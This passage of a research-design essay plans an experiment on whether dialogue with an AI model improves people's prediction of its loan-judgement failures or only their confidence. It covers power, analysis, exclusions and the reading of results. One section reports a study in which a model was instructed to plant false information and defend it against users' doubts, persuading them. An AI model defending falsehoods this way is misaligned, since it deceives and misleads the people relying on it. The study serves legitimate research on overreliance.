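where *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A difference of 0.3 takes about 175 people per group, or 700 for all four. A difference of 0.2 takes about 390 per group, or 1,560 in total. If one in five doesn't come back for the second test, researchers need to start with about 220 or 490 per group.

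If scores on the 40-item test have a standard deviation of four items, 0.3 standard deviations is 1.2 items. The one-item gain in the example above is smaller, and detecting it would take about 250 people per group. The increase in the illusion is easier to detect, because if the illusion has a standard deviation of six items, a three-item increase is half a standard deviation and takes 63 people per group. Small studies are therefore more likely to find that dialogue adds to the illusion than that it adds to understanding, even when it does both.

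A short test before the learning phase would make the comparison more precise. Mindlin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between first and final scores among people who read a report. At that correlation, adjusting for the first score would reduce the number of people needed by about 18%.

Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that there is none. In Lukassen and colleagues' first experiment, for instance, adding a written explanation multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 0.83, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.47 to 1.48, which is compatible with considerable harm or benefit. The researchers therefore defined a range of effects too small to matter and calculated how likely the true effect was to lie inside it. When they compared judges who had the explanation and all the figures with judges who had neither, the probability that the effect was too small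 to matter was only 35%.

The loan experiment could treat any difference of less than one item as too small to matter. If there were no true difference, an experiment with 175 people per group would rule out a one-item difference only about half the time, while one with 390 per group would do so more than nine times out of ten. The larger sample is better if a finding of "no benefit" is to be convincing.

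### Analysing the results

Each person judges 40 applications, and many people judge each application, so the answers are not independent of one another. Some people will give high probabilities throughout, and some applications will look risky to everyone. A mixed model allows for both:

*p* = *a* + *bF* + *cD* + *d*(*F* × *D*) + person + application

*F* is 1 if the AI model fails on the application and 0 otherwise. *D* is 1 for the dialogue group and 0 for the report group. The last two terms are random effects, which adjust for each person and each application. Suppose report readers give an average probability of failure of 55% when the model fails and 45% when it succeeds. The ten-point difference is *b*. If dialogue users give 60% and 44%, their difference is 16 points. The extra six points are *d* (not the effect size above), which measures how much better dialogue users separate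 failures from successes. The full statistical model should also let *b* vary between people and the effect of dialogue vary between applications.

Before collecting data, researchers should register an analysis with two main tests, which compare the dialogue and report conditions on discrimination and on the illusion score. Running two tests raises the risk of a false positive, so they should use a correction such as Holm's, as Lukassen and colleagues did. The correction would require about a fifth more participants.

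The registration must also state whom researchers will exclude. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that Costello and colleagues applied their screening criteria inconsistently between the manuscript and the published analysis. They released corrected data in September 2026, and the data record still describes a fall of about 20% in conspiracy beliefs that lasted two months. The main finding appears to have survived the correction, but a smaller effect might not have.

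It is safest to exclude participants only for things that happened before they were assigned to a group, such as failing an attention check at the start. Researchers should never exclude someone for misunderstanding the model, since the test measures that understanding. They also need to stop participants from asking another AI for the answers. Anthis and colleagues blocked pasting into their study page and monitored clicks and time. These measures help, but participants can still type the question into a phone.

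### When few people use the chat

Some people in the dialogue group will barely use the chatbot, as in the bike-rental study. The main analysis should still include them and compare everyone by the group to which they were assigned. Dropping them, or comparing heavy users with light ones, could exaggerate the benefit of dialogue, because people who ask many questions are probably more motivated and might have done better with a report too.

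This measures the effect of *offering* a chatbot. Suppose 40% of the dialogue group use it, and the group's average score is 0.8 items higher than it would have been without the chatbot. If access alone did nothing for the others, the users gained an average of 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2 items. To measure the effect of a conversation more directly, researchers could require everyone in both chat groups to ask at least five questions. In the study of unfolding conspiracy theories, the people who discussed their belief with the language model also had five-turn conversations.

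### What conversation logs can add

Researchers can study logs of the conversations for clues to why dialogue helped or failed. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people who did three tasks with a language model. They planted false information in the model's answers and measured how much of it affected people's work. They then used a program to group similar stretches of behaviour and looked for groups associated with high or low overreliance.

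People who accepted more false information copied and pasted more often and kept returning to the model's answers. Those who accepted less tended to read the task carefully first and edit what they pasted. In one task, people ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert. Nine people who relied heavily on the model paused, seemed to doubt it and asked follow-up questions, such as "But there is no air on the moon?", but still accepted its answers. One wrote that the model "convinced me".

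These nine would have looked like careful users if judged by how many follow-up questions they asked. However, Liu and colleagues had instructed the model to defend its false answers, so more questions were unlikely to expose the errors. A chatbot that admitted mistakes might have produced a different pattern. The researchers also warn that time pressure, low motivation or lack of knowledge could cause the same behaviour, and that they have too little data to predict overreliance from it.

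In the loan experiment, two raters who don't know the participants' scores could read the conversations and note whether each person asked about the model's mistakes, tested an edited application or challenged an answer. They could also mark the chatbot's false answers and check whether people later based predictions on them. This would suggest which questions help people, but wouldn't prove that they do. To test whether a question helps, researchers would have to prompt randomly chosen participants to ask it.

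### What the results could show

| Number predicted correctly | Number people expected to get right | What this would show |
|---|---|---|
| Higher after dialogue than after the report | Higher by the same amount | Dialogue improves the prediction of failures without adding to the illusion. |
| Higher after dialogue than after the report | Higher by a larger amount | Dialogue adds both understanding and illusion. |
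| Within one item after dialogue and the report | Higher after dialogue | Dialogue adds only illusion. |
| No higher after the sham than after examples only | As high after the sham as after real dialogue | Chatting can make people confident even if they learn nothing about the model. |
| Equally high after dialogue and the report, and lower after examples only | About the same after dialogue and the report | The explanation helps, but being able to ask questions adds little. |
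| Within one item in all four groups | Any result | Explanations add little to examples for failures of this kind. |
| Higher after dialogue at first, but not ten days later | Higher after dialogue both times | The extra understanding fades and the confidence remains. |
| Higher after dialogue for easy successes and hard failures, but lower for easy failures and hard successes | Any result | Dialogue encourages people to judge the model as they would judge a person. |
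| Lower after dialogue than after examples only | Any result | The conversation misleads people or distracts them from the examples. |
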